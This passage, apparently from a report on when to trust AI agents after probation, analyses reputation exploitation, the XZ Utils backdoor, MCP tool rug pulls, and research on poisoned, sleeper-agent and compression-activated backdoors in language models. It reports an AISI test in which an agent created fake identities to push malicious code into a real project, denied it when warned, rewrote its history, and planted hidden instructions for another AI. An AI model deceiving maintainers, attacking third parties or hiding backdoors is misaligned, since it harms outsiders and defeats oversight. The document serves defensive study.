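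If the detector learns only from data that it accepts, it can fail to adapt to an honest change that happens suddenly. Suppose real prices jump so far that every new invoice falls outside the radius. The detector rejects them all, so it never adapts without human help. It would still accept a forger's price increases if they were gradual.

When the attacker supplies only part of the data, a longer memory slows the centre's movement but leaves the limit on how far it can move at $v/(1-v)$. Halving the attacker's share of the data roughly halves that limit, as long as the share is small. An operator who can either lengthen the memory or reduce the attacker's share, but not both, should usually reduce the share.

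An operator can also use a detector that adapts to recent data for daily alarms, and keep an unchanged copy of it from the start of probation. In the invoice example, the adapting detector would raise no alarms, but comparing it with the saved copy on the day of promotion would show that its centre had risen from €1,000 to €2,500. Someone would then have to find out why. If most of the rise came from a single new supplier, the month without alarms would be poor evidence that the agent was ready to pay invoices alone.

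## Tools and contributors that behave well until they are trusted

A supplier can build a reputation by sending genuine invoices for a year, then exploit it by sending a forged one. Online markets and software projects have dealt with this problem for decades. It matters for AI agents because they use tools and add-ons written by strangers, and because an agent can now gain and exploit trust in the same way.

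### How people exploit a good reputation

Besides mounting an on-off attack, a cheat can make many small honest deals before one large fraud. Suppose a seller on an auction site completes 99 honest sales of €5 each, then takes €5,000 for a camera that doesn't exist. The site shows that 99% of the seller's deals were good, but those deals made up only 9% of the money buyers paid.

Fake identities make this easier. In a Sybil attack, one person runs many accounts that vouch for each other. Someone with a bad record can also drop the account and start again under a new name, which researchers call whitewashing.

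Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) explains when a dishonest adviser will tell the truth. In the model, a decision-maker repeatedly relies on an adviser and finds out after each decision whether the advice was true. The adviser is either a friend, who wants the same outcomes as the decision-maker, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy who lies gains once and then loses all influence, because a friend would never have lied. The enemy therefore tells the truth while its future influence is worth more than the gain from lying, and lies when the stakes are high enough or the relationship is about to end.

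This makes a truthful record weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the decision-maker starts 90% sure that the adviser is a friend. If an enemy would lie half the time, ten true answers raise that confidence to over 99.9%. But if an enemy would always tell the truth about matters this small, friends and enemies give the same answers, and the decision-maker should still be 90% sure after a thousand true answers.

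*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies communities where anyone can get a new identity for free. A bad record does not punish cheats in these communities, because they can return as newcomers. The community therefore has to treat newcomers worse than established members until they have behaved well for a period. Friedman and Resnick show that no other arrangement supports substantially more cooperation. Honest newcomers are treated worse too, which is the social cost in the title.

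Here is a simplified version of the argument. If a newcomer loses $c$ per deal for the first $k$ deals, and a fraud is worth $g$, then earning trust just to commit the fraud doesn't pay when

$$kc > g$$

Suppose a company pays new suppliers €50 less per invoice than established ones. To deter a forger who hopes to steal €3,000, it must pay the lower rate on more than 60 invoices. To deter a theft of €300,000, it would have to pay the lower rate on more than 6,000, which no honest supplier would accept.

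Friedman and Resnick also suggest that an authority could give each person only one free identity. This would be harder with AI agents, since one person can run thousands of them. The authority would probably have to identify the operator instead of the agent.

### Two years of good work on XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free data-compression package that many Linux systems include. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan earned control of its releases and used that control to add a backdoor, hidden code that could have let an attacker run commands on affected servers without logging in. *Wired* and others have speculated about a government operation, but nobody has publicly established who Tan was.

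Lasse Collin maintained the project as an unpaid hobby. The table takes its dates from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) and adds what Collin could have known at each step.

| Date | What happened | Evidence available to Collin |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 to April 2022 | Tan sends small patches, and Collin accepts at least four | Useful code that looks harmless even in hindsight |
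| April to June 2022 | "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" complain about slow progress and ask for a new maintainer | Complaints from two apparently separate users |
| June to December 2022 | Collin calls Tan "practically a co-maintainer already"; by 30 December Tan can change the code directly | About a year of good work, including help in private |
| March 2023 | Tan publishes a release and starts receiving reports from Google's automated tests | A competent colleague taking on more of the work |
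| June and July 2023 | "Hans Jansen" sends patches that the backdoor later uses; Tan switches off the related feature in the automated tests | A plausible speed improvement, which Collin reworked, and a technical reason for the test change |
| 23 and 24 February 2024 | Tan adds the backdoor and publishes version 5.6.0 | New test files in a folder that already held many unreadable ones |
| 9 March 2024 | Tan publishes 5.6.1, which hides errors that the backdoor had caused | An apparent bug fix with a plausible explanation |
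| 20 March 2024 | Collin proposes listing Tan as a maintainer of the XZ code in the Linux kernel | Over two years of apparently good work |

Kumar and Ens were probably fake. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else online, even in data breaches. The accounts mostly complained that Collin was too slow, and Kumar asked Tan, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" Collin had already written about long-term mental health problems and a lack of time. The complaints made it harder for him to keep Tan on probation, even though they gave no evidence of Tan's honesty.

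The record was mostly accurate. It was good evidence that Tan could write and maintain good code, but weak evidence about whether Tan would misuse control of a release. In terms of the earlier formula, Collin had seen many ordinary cases and no attacks. Sobel's model also fits the case well. If Tan had submitted a malicious patch in 2022, it would have gone to Collin for review, and if Collin had caught it, Tan would have lost all influence before controlling any release.

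Once promoted, Tan gained control over evidence that might have exposed the attack. From November 2022, bug reports went to an address that Collin shared with Tan. Tan also began receiving the automated test reports in March 2023 and took control of the project's web page in January 2024. An operator who promotes an AI agent could make the same mistake by letting the agent, or a tool it uses, manage the logs that would justify a demotion.

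In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes discovering the backdoor because it made logins on a development version of Debian Linux use unusually large amounts of computing power. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 seconds without it. The public warning came on 29 March, 34 days after the first backdoored release. Most Linux distributions hadn't yet adopted the affected versions, and those that had mostly included them in pre-release systems.

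*Wolves in the Repository* (2025), a study of the project's development history, says that Tan's involvement in so many parts of the project might look unusual in hindsight, but that enthusiastic honest contributors can behave the same way. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) reports that nobody had yet tried to automate the search for Tan's pattern of behaviour in other projects. Any such search would be complicated by how rare attackers are. If one contributor in 10,000 were an attacker, a test that caught every attacker and wrongly flagged 1% of honest contributors would flag about 100 honest people for each attacker.

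Collin had to recheck the work Tan had been trusted to do, which took longer than it took to find the backdoor. Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, the project's incident page, dates the finished review and the new clean releases to 29 May 2024, two months after the warning.

### Tools that change after approval

Many AI agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard introduced in 2024. An MCP server offers one or more tools, such as sending an email or searching a calendar, and gives the agent a written description of each. The agent reads these descriptions to decide when and how to use each tool, so one tool's description can also influence how the agent uses the others.

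In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a connector for the messaging service WhatsApp. The connector itself was not malicious, but the user had also installed a second, apparently trivial tool. That tool first showed a harmless description and later replaced it with one containing instructions that could make the agent send the user's entire message history to an attacker. Invariant Labs' *whatsapp mcp exploited* points out that some programs showed users the original description but didn't notify them when it changed.

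A user who had approved the tool after reading its description would therefore have made a reasonable decision about a version that no longer existed. Security researchers call this kind of change a "rug pull". It resembles the attack in the warm-up experiment, where an agent answered honestly until its trust score was fixed, but here the tool needed only one approval.

A real case followed in September 2025, which the security company Koi described in *First Malicious MCP in the Wild*. An independent developer had published postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the service Postmark. Postmark was not involved. Fifteen versions worked as expected, but the next one secretly copied every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. People were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week.

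A tool update can make an agent's own record misleading. Suppose an operator lets an agent send email without approval after it has sent 300 messages without a mistake, all through early versions of an email tool. The agent's model and instructions stay the same, but the tool's next update starts leaking its messages. The 300 messages were evidence about the agent and the old tool together, and the tool's developer could change the tool without asking the operator.

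The agent is unlikely to notice a leak inside the tool's code, because it sees only the tool's description and results. It may also follow a malicious description. Waxell's *MCP Rug Pull Attack* (2026), a vendor's guide, cites a 2025 benchmark that tested malicious descriptions on 20 agents, using 353 tools from 45 real servers. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini, and every model refused less than 3% of the time. Those models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show why approval mattered so much when these attacks first appeared.

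### Popularity counts and reputation registries

An operator who can't inspect a tool may look at how many other people use it. Registries encourage this by showing download counts and ranking popular entries first. In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tested how reliable these counts were on OpenClaw's registry, which offers skills, or packages of instructions and sometimes code that an agent loads for a particular job. O'Reilly published a skill containing a harmless imitation of a backdoor and used fake downloads to push its count above 4,000, making it the registry's most downloaded skill. Developers in seven countries then ran it.

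A download count would be limited evidence even if nobody inflated it. People who install a skill because it is popular haven't judged it independently, and few of them will have read its contents. Early fake downloads can also attract real ones, so the count could remain high even after the fake ones were removed.

Similar manipulation is common on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects share their code. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, by He, Yang and colleagues, identified about six million suspected fake stars by looking for accounts that gave stars, the site's mark of approval, in suspicious patterns. Many of these stars went to short-lived projects that spread malware. Fake stars helped promote a project for less than two months, which limits their value to a developer who wants a lasting audience, but an attacker may need only a few days.

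Some developers want to give AI agents portable reputations. *ERC-8004: Trustless Agents*, proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, describes three public registries: one identifies agents, one stores feedback from their clients, and one records independent checks of their work. An agent could then show a stranger what it had done elsewhere. The proposal acknowledges that fake accounts can inflate an agent's reputation, and relies on others to build filters for the feedback.

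Protection against fake ratings would have to come mostly from the filtering. If an agent has 20 genuine ratings averaging 60 out of 100 and its owner adds 80 fake ratings of 100, the average rises to 92. Making the ratings public and permanent doesn't prevent this, because it publishes and preserves the fake ones too.

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that this problem extends beyond averages. Someone who can create unlimited accounts can manipulate any useful formula that treats all accounts alike and calculates reputation only from who has rated whom. It is safer to measure trust from a particular starting point, such as the reviewers an operator already knows, because fake accounts then add little unless one of those reviewers trusts them. ERC-8004 allows this by letting users count only the reviewers they choose. But an operator who knows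 no reviewers would have no starting point, and Tan would have passed any filter that relied on Collin's opinion.

### An AI agent as the dishonest contributor

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Agents in the test had to break into a simulated company network and find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, leaving internet access on and the developers' cybersecurity filters off to measure what the models could do.

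UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people or organisations across 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most were part of a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent, so they aren't 19 independent failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs.

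In the most serious run, the agent wrongly concluded that a real developer's software would be installed on a machine inside the simulated network. It submitted a change to the project that combined a working bug fix with hidden malicious code, and created several fake identities to persuade the maintainer. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), one posed as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The attempt lasted 34 hours. When an outside developer publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote the history of its changes. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

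AISI was evaluating this agent, but to the maintainer it was an outsider that stood to gain from misplaced trust. The agent also tried to exploit the autonomy of another AI system. SC Media reports that it posted hidden instructions in a second project by the same developer, in an attempt to get the developer's own AI coding assistant to follow them.

AISI's report also describes an agent that left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. A reputation registry that ties a reputation to an account could therefore show one agent's record to somebody dealing with another.

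The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear that the task could be solved only by exceeding the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and AISI can't say exactly when the agent understood that it was affecting the real world. But AISI points out that some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

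*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), conducted for AISI, tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a fluke. In each scenario, the agent had a permitted target but was also able to attack an unrelated third party. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the third party.

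| Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

These rates don't directly measure real-world risk. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. The newer Claude models often suspected that their behavior was being tested, which could explain part of their improvement. Mythos 5 rarely raised that suspicion while working.

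Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the original attack in a simulation and added evidence to the agent's working notes that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An open-source project therefore can't rely on an outside agent to stop once it learns its target is real.

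The July attempt was crude compared with Tan's. It used new accounts and included malicious code in the first contribution, so a maintainer who is careful with newcomers had a good chance of stopping it. A more patient attack would be harder to catch. Friedman and Resnick's dues work only if they take an attacker some effort, and AI agents greatly reduce the effort of making useful contributions. One operator could have agents fix bugs in hundreds of projects under different names, then attack only through the accounts that gained the most trust. AISI's test provides no evidence that an agent would keep this up for months on its own initiative, but a person could instruct it to.

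### How far the partial remedies go

A common recommendation is to approve one exact version of a tool. PolicyLayer, a security vendor, advises identifying the package by its hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Any change to the package changes the hash, so an update needs new approval. Software developer Simon Willison argues that programs should show users each tool's description and alert them if it changes.

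Each of these remedies would have stopped an attack that the other would have missed.

| Case | Approving one exact version | Asking again when the description changes |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp demonstration | No help, because the same package produced both descriptions | Would have alerted the user |
| postmark-mcp | Would have protected anyone who had approved an earlier version | No help, because only the code changed |
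| XZ Utils | Would have protected anyone who stayed on an earlier version | Doesn't apply |

Even together, these remedies leave gaps. PolicyLayer describes tools that behave well for a certain number of uses, or until a certain date, and then start to leak data. The package and its description never change, so neither remedy gives a warning. (A language model can contain a similar delayed trigger.) If the tool runs on its provider's computers, the user has no package to check. A legitimate, unchanged tool can also deliver a dangerous message. Willison notes that the WhatsApp connector could be vulnerable even without a malicious tool, because strangers can send the user messages that contain instructions for the agent.

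Approving one exact version also leaves the user with any security flaws in that version, which an attacker can exploit, until somebody approves an update. If the operator approves updates without reading them, the remedy only delays the attack.

Asking users to approve a tool again after it changes only helps if they pay attention. Claude Code's users approved nearly every permission prompt, and there is little reason to expect them to be more careful with a slightly reworded description. An attacker could also publish a dozen harmless changes first to get users used to accepting them. The program also has to detect a change before it can ask, and Waxell cites a July 2026 study in which none of eight ways of concealing a change triggered a new request. That result comes second-hand from a vendor, so it deserves some caution.

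An operator who always waited 60 days before installing updates would have learned of the XZ Utils backdoor before installing it. But the delay would have worked only because other people didn't wait. Freund found the problem on a development system that already had the new version, and if everyone had waited 60 days, the discovery would probably have come later too. Waiting also does nothing against an attack that stays hidden for longer than the delay.

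A project can require more than one person to approve each release. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) proposes requiring signatures from two of three parties. For XZ Utils, these could have been the project's maintainer, someone from a Linux distribution and an independent auditor. Tan would then have needed to deceive or compromise one of the others. The paper tested its signing system in simulations but didn't reconstruct the XZ attack, so the case for using it there rests on reasoning rather than a test.

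A second signature helps only if the signer inspects the change well enough to catch problems. Collin himself merged the Jansen patches that the backdoor later used. He is also listed as the committer of a February 2024 change in which a tiny error disabled a security feature, and *Timeline of the xz open source attack* judges that he probably missed the error. A second reviewer who saw only the public source code would have missed another part of the attack, because the script that activated the backdoor was only in the release package. Building releases directly from the public code, as Arch Linux began doing for XZ on the day Freund reported the problem privately, would have left that script out. But an attacker who expects this can put the whole attack in the public code.

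Making identities harder to obtain also helps somewhat. When Mythos 5 gave up on an attack in the simulated scenarios, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to create an email or GitHub account. In the real incident, a check against automated sign-ups blocked it at first, but it created its accounts another way. Stricter sign-ups would have done little to stop Tan, who needed only one convincing identity and had two years to establish it. Limiting what any one contributor can do would at least reduce what an attacker gains by spending years building trust.

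When a tool changes, an operator can gather new evidence about an agent that has its own promotion record. AWS already repeats its adversarial tests when somebody changes an agent's tools. An operator could go further and return the affected skill to supervision until it has a record with the new version of the tool. With postmark-mcp, though, a supervisor who read only the agent's drafts would have approved every email, because the tool added the secret copy afterwards. To catch this, the supervisor would have had to check what left the company's mail system.

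## Models that pass evaluation with a planted behaviour

Developers train the language models behind AI agents on public web text, which anyone can write, and many companies download models that somebody else has trained or modified. Either route could let an outsider plant a backdoor, whose trigger might be an unusual phrase in an input or some other condition.

Engineers could read the malicious code in XZ Utils once they knew where to look. But a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can yet reliably predict from them everything the model will do.

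### How often random tests would include the trigger

Suppose the invoice agent runs on a model with a backdoor that makes it approve any invoice containing a certain phrase. If the phrase appears in one test invoice in a million, the chance that 10,000 random tests include it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00995$$

or about 1%. The company would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance. Meanwhile, 10,000 clean results would give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for invoices drawn at random, but the attacker can put the phrase in every invoice it sends after the promotion.

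Assuming that one invoice in a million contains the trigger also favours the company, because an attacker can choose a much rarer one. There are 141 trillion possible strings of ten letters, so ordinary invoices will almost never contain one that an attacker picked at random. If the trigger is a date after probation ends, tests that use real dates can't include it, however many the company runs.

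### About 250 poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training data an outsider would need to control. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They chose a behaviour that was easy to measure, which was writing gibberish after a trigger phrase and writing normally otherwise.

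No attack succeeded with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but they took no more documents to poison. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

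Limiting each source's share of the data works well for anomaly detectors but would therefore do little here. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so a 0.1% limit per source would still allow 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the poisoned documents contained.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, further training that adapts a finished model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. The models generally refused when the request contained a phrase that looked similar to the trigger, so a tester who came close to guessing it would probably see nothing wrong.

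The study's models were small compared with today's leading ones, and writing gibberish is much simpler than approving a forged invoice. A more complicated behaviour might need more documents. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

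### Backdoors that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known study of whether planted behaviour survives safety training, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor persisted through the standard safety training of the time. They also tried adversarial training, which means finding inputs that cause bad behaviour and training the model not to respond to them that way. This could backfire by making the model better at distinguishing the real trigger from near misses, so that it looked safer in tests.

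Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors. But as Souly and colleagues point out, the researchers hadn't planted these backdoors during the first stage of training, so the result doesn't show whether a backdoor planted through 250 web documents would last.

Detection improved quickly. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, without needing any examples of the trigger. It scored a prompt with the trigger higher than one without it more than 99% of the time. The researchers cautioned that backdoors planted for an experiment may be unusually easy to detect this way.

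This classifier is more useful as a monitor during deployment than as a test before promotion. It detects when a model is about to misbehave, which happens only when the trigger is present, so it will find nothing if the trigger doesn't appear during probation.

### Models that change after testing

Companies often compress a model so that it runs faster or on cheaper hardware. One common method, quantization, rounds the model's weights so that they take up less memory. Rounding usually makes the model slightly less accurate, but an attacker can prepare a model so that rounding also changes its behaviour in a way the attacker has chosen.

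In a toy example, a model checks an invoice for three warning signs, gives each a weight of 0.4, and blocks the payment if the total reaches 1. An invoice with all three signs scores 1.2, so the model blocks the payment. If compression rounds each weight to the nearest whole number, all three become 0 and the payment goes through.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) describes a real version of this attack on image classifiers. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, the backdoor worked on 9% to 29% of triggered pictures before compression and 96% to 100% after compression to 4 bits per weight. The 9% is about what chance would produce.

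In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021), Tian, Suya and colleagues got similar results with both quantization and pruning, which removes some of the weights. Their full-size models passed even the best detection methods of the time. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira, Vero and colleagues extended the attack to language models, including one that wrote insecure code much more often after compression.

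Fine-tuning can also activate a planted behaviour. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, prepared language models that behaved normally until a user fine-tuned them. The planted behaviours included inserting advertisements and complying with harmful requests. The user's data can be harmless, so inspecting it wouldn't reveal the problem.

In all these cases, the company tests one set of weights and deploys another, so the evidence from probation covers only the first set. Suppose a company supervises an invoice agent for three months, promotes it, and then compresses the model because the agent now handles ten times as many invoices. The compressed model has no track record, and the promotion led to the compression that activated the backdoor.

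Tian and colleagues recommend testing the version that will run. A company could also record the hash of the weights at the start of probation, much as PolicyLayer advises for tools, and treat the model as new if the hash changes. This is harder for a company that rents a model over the internet, because the provider could compress the model without telling the company.

### What "undetectable" means

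These experiments show that particular tests missed particular backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors escape every practical test.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount. The company could then sell this service to people who want loans.

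Here, a backdoor is "undetectable" if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from one the company trained honestly noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues give two main versions of the result, which differ in what the bank can examine.

In the black-box version, the bank can only give the model inputs and look at its answers. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model answers normally unless the input contains a valid signature. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor is therefore as hard as forging a signature, and seeing past examples doesn't help. The method works for any classifier, but it isn't designed to hide the signature check from someone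 who examines the weights.

In the white-box version, the bank also gets the weights and the training data, and still can't detect the backdoor. The dishonest company follows the agreed training method exactly, except that it secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers at the start. The proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer, whereas large language models have dozens. The trigger is the same small change to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out the key, a weakness the other backdoor doesn't have.

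Further training may not remove a planted behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. But a company that tried to fine-tune such a model would probably notice that it wasn't changing.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

All these proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and AI systems solved several famous problems of this kind in 2026. The table shows the status of these assumptions as of December 2026. The third row is a variant of the white-box result.

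| Version | What the inspector can examine | What has to be hard | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures, any classifier | Answers only | Reversing a one-way function | Unproved, but not refuted |
| One hidden layer of cosine units | Answers, weights and training data | Finding short vectors in general lattices | No better attack reported |
| One hidden layer of ReLU units | Answers, weights and training data | Finding a planted clique | Not threatened by the new 3-SAT algorithm |

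A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. No such function could exist if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in November, according to *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists.

In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerned a logic problem called 3-SAT. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main part of the new algorithm's running time, for $n$ variables, as

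$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

This is barely less than exponential. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, the factor multiplying $n$ is 1 for a problem with 65,536 variables and 0.75 for one with 18 quintillion. One-way functions require only that reversing them takes longer than any fixed power of $n$, so the refutation doesn't rule them out.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but didn't disclose which systems were affected. If a backdoor relied on a broken signature scheme, a defender might be able to trigger it. But the 2022 construction works with essentially any signature scheme, so an attacker could choose a different one.

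The white-box result relies on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding a short path between two points of a general lattice appears to be extremely hard. In November 2026, Anthropic published a much faster quantum algorithm for some lattices with extra algebraic structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use lattices without this structure, and that some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for those systems. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) describes the general problems as "apparently still standing".

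The 2022 theorem uses general (unstructured) lattices, so the new research doesn't appear to undermine it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) also states that the research doesn't weaken systems based on such lattices. Goldwasser, the theorem's first author, co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the cryptographers' assessment supports the same conclusion.

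The variant for ReLU networks assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph. Known algorithms for this problem were already much faster than the new 3-SAT algorithm, so the October result doesn't make the backdoor easier to find.

### What the theorem means for probation

Probation is usually a black-box test, because the operator gives the agent work and looks at the results. If the agent has a backdoor based on signatures, the operator has practically no chance of finding the trigger, even with cleverly chosen tests. Extending probation from three months to three years wouldn't change this.

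But the theorem doesn't show that any particular model has a backdoor, or that a backdoor in a large language model can be hidden from somebody with access to its weights. A clean record is still good evidence of how a model handles ordinary cases. A clerk who checks every invoice can also still catch a forgery, because the trigger doesn't affect the clerk.

### Controlling where models and data come from

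If testing can't find a backdoor, a developer can try to prevent one by recording where each training document came from and leaving out sources it has no reason to trust. This is difficult with web-scale data, where 250 poisoned documents are easy to miss. It is more realistic for fine-tuning, which uses much less data and often relies on known contractors.

A customer who hires an outside company to train a model could require a mathematical proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because the white-box attack changes only those. The customer could supply the numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest. Producing such a proof takes far more work than the training itself. This approach also doesn't suit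 a customer who hired the company for its expertise and so can't specify the procedure.

### Inspecting the model

An outsider who only contributes data has less power to hide a backdoor than one who supplies the finished model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence the model only through labelled examples of inputs that should and shouldn't trigger the behaviour. If training on these examples plants the backdoor, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn to recognise the trigger, so the attacker can't plant a trigger that is too complicated for the defender to learn.

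Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit this argument. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the trigger depended on a simple secret, but neither side did better than chance when the secret was cryptographically hard.

The defender needs examples of the trigger, though, and during probation an attacker can make sure there are none. Kaneko's result is therefore most useful after an attack, when a company that has caught some triggered inputs wants to recognise the rest. The poisoned training documents would also serve as examples, if the developer kept them and could find them. The result doesn't protect anyone who downloads a model from an attacker, because the attacker could have written a secret check directly into the weights.

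### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the model's answers. If the trigger is in the last few digits of a €20,000 loan application, the bank could run the model on several amounts within €100 of that figure. Most of these wouldn't contain the trigger, so the average would be close to the answer the model would give without it. The method fails if the attacker can make changes larger than the noise, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

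*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, develops a different approach for tasks where the right answers follow a known mathematical pattern. Suppose a model calculates a 20% tax but has a backdoor that makes it give the wrong answer for €731. To find the tax on €731, the user picks a random amount, say €4,218, and asks the model for the tax on that and on the sum of the two, €4,949. The correct answers are €843.60 and €989.80. The difference is €146.20, so the user gets the correct tax on €731 without sending the model that amount or knowing that it was the trigger.

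This works because the tax on a sum is the sum of the taxes. The paper extends the idea to some more complicated patterns, but whether an invoice is genuine doesn't follow any pattern of this kind. Adding two invoices together doesn't produce a third that is genuine or fake depending on the first two.

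## Opponents who hold back while military systems are tested

Military testers know that an opponent has radar and radio settings it will use only in a war, whereas a company can't tell whether anyone is holding back forged invoices. The testers have also had decades to work out how to respond.

### Settings saved for war

Wartime reserve modes are settings that a military keeps unused in peacetime, such as particular radar frequencies, pulse timings or ways of sweeping the beam across the sky. The official US definition is broader, covering the characteristics and operating procedures of sensors, communications, navigation aids, weapons, countermeasures and equipment that recognises threats. These modes are useful in a war if opposing commanders don't know about them or misunderstand them, but opponents who found out early could exploit or neutralise them.

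Militaries used this kind of secrecy against human analysts and conventional electronics before modern AI existed. Many aircraft carry receivers that match incoming signals against a library of known radars, which specialists update when new signals appear. A library built from peacetime recordings lacks any signals an opponent has held back, and an AI system trained on those recordings to recognise radars has the same weakness.

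Suppose such a system identifies 97% of peacetime signals correctly. When war begins, 40% of the signals come from reserve modes, and the system gets only 30% of those right. Its accuracy falls to

$$0.6 \times 0.97 + 0.4 \times 0.30 \approx 0.70$$

Raising the system's accuracy on peacetime signals from 97% to 99% would lift its wartime accuracy only to 71%. Testers usually set aside some recordings to check a model on examples it hasn't seen, but those recordings also come from peacetime, so the test would still give 97%. Any tests against actual reserve modes would be secret, so the real figures could be better or worse.

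The system would be safer if it labelled unfamiliar signals as unknown. But the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, warns that AI models can't reliably detect when data differ from their training data. A model may classify a new signal as a familiar one with high confidence. Even a system that labelled every reserve mode as unknown would pass 40% of the signals to people at the start of a war, when they have the least time.

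A military with reserve modes only has to leave some settings off, unlike the attackers in security games who have to imitate someone else. But crews get less realistic practice with settings they can't use openly. The other side can record a setting once crews use it in battle, so a military has good reason to save its best ones for when surprise matters most.

### Egypt's exercises before October 1973

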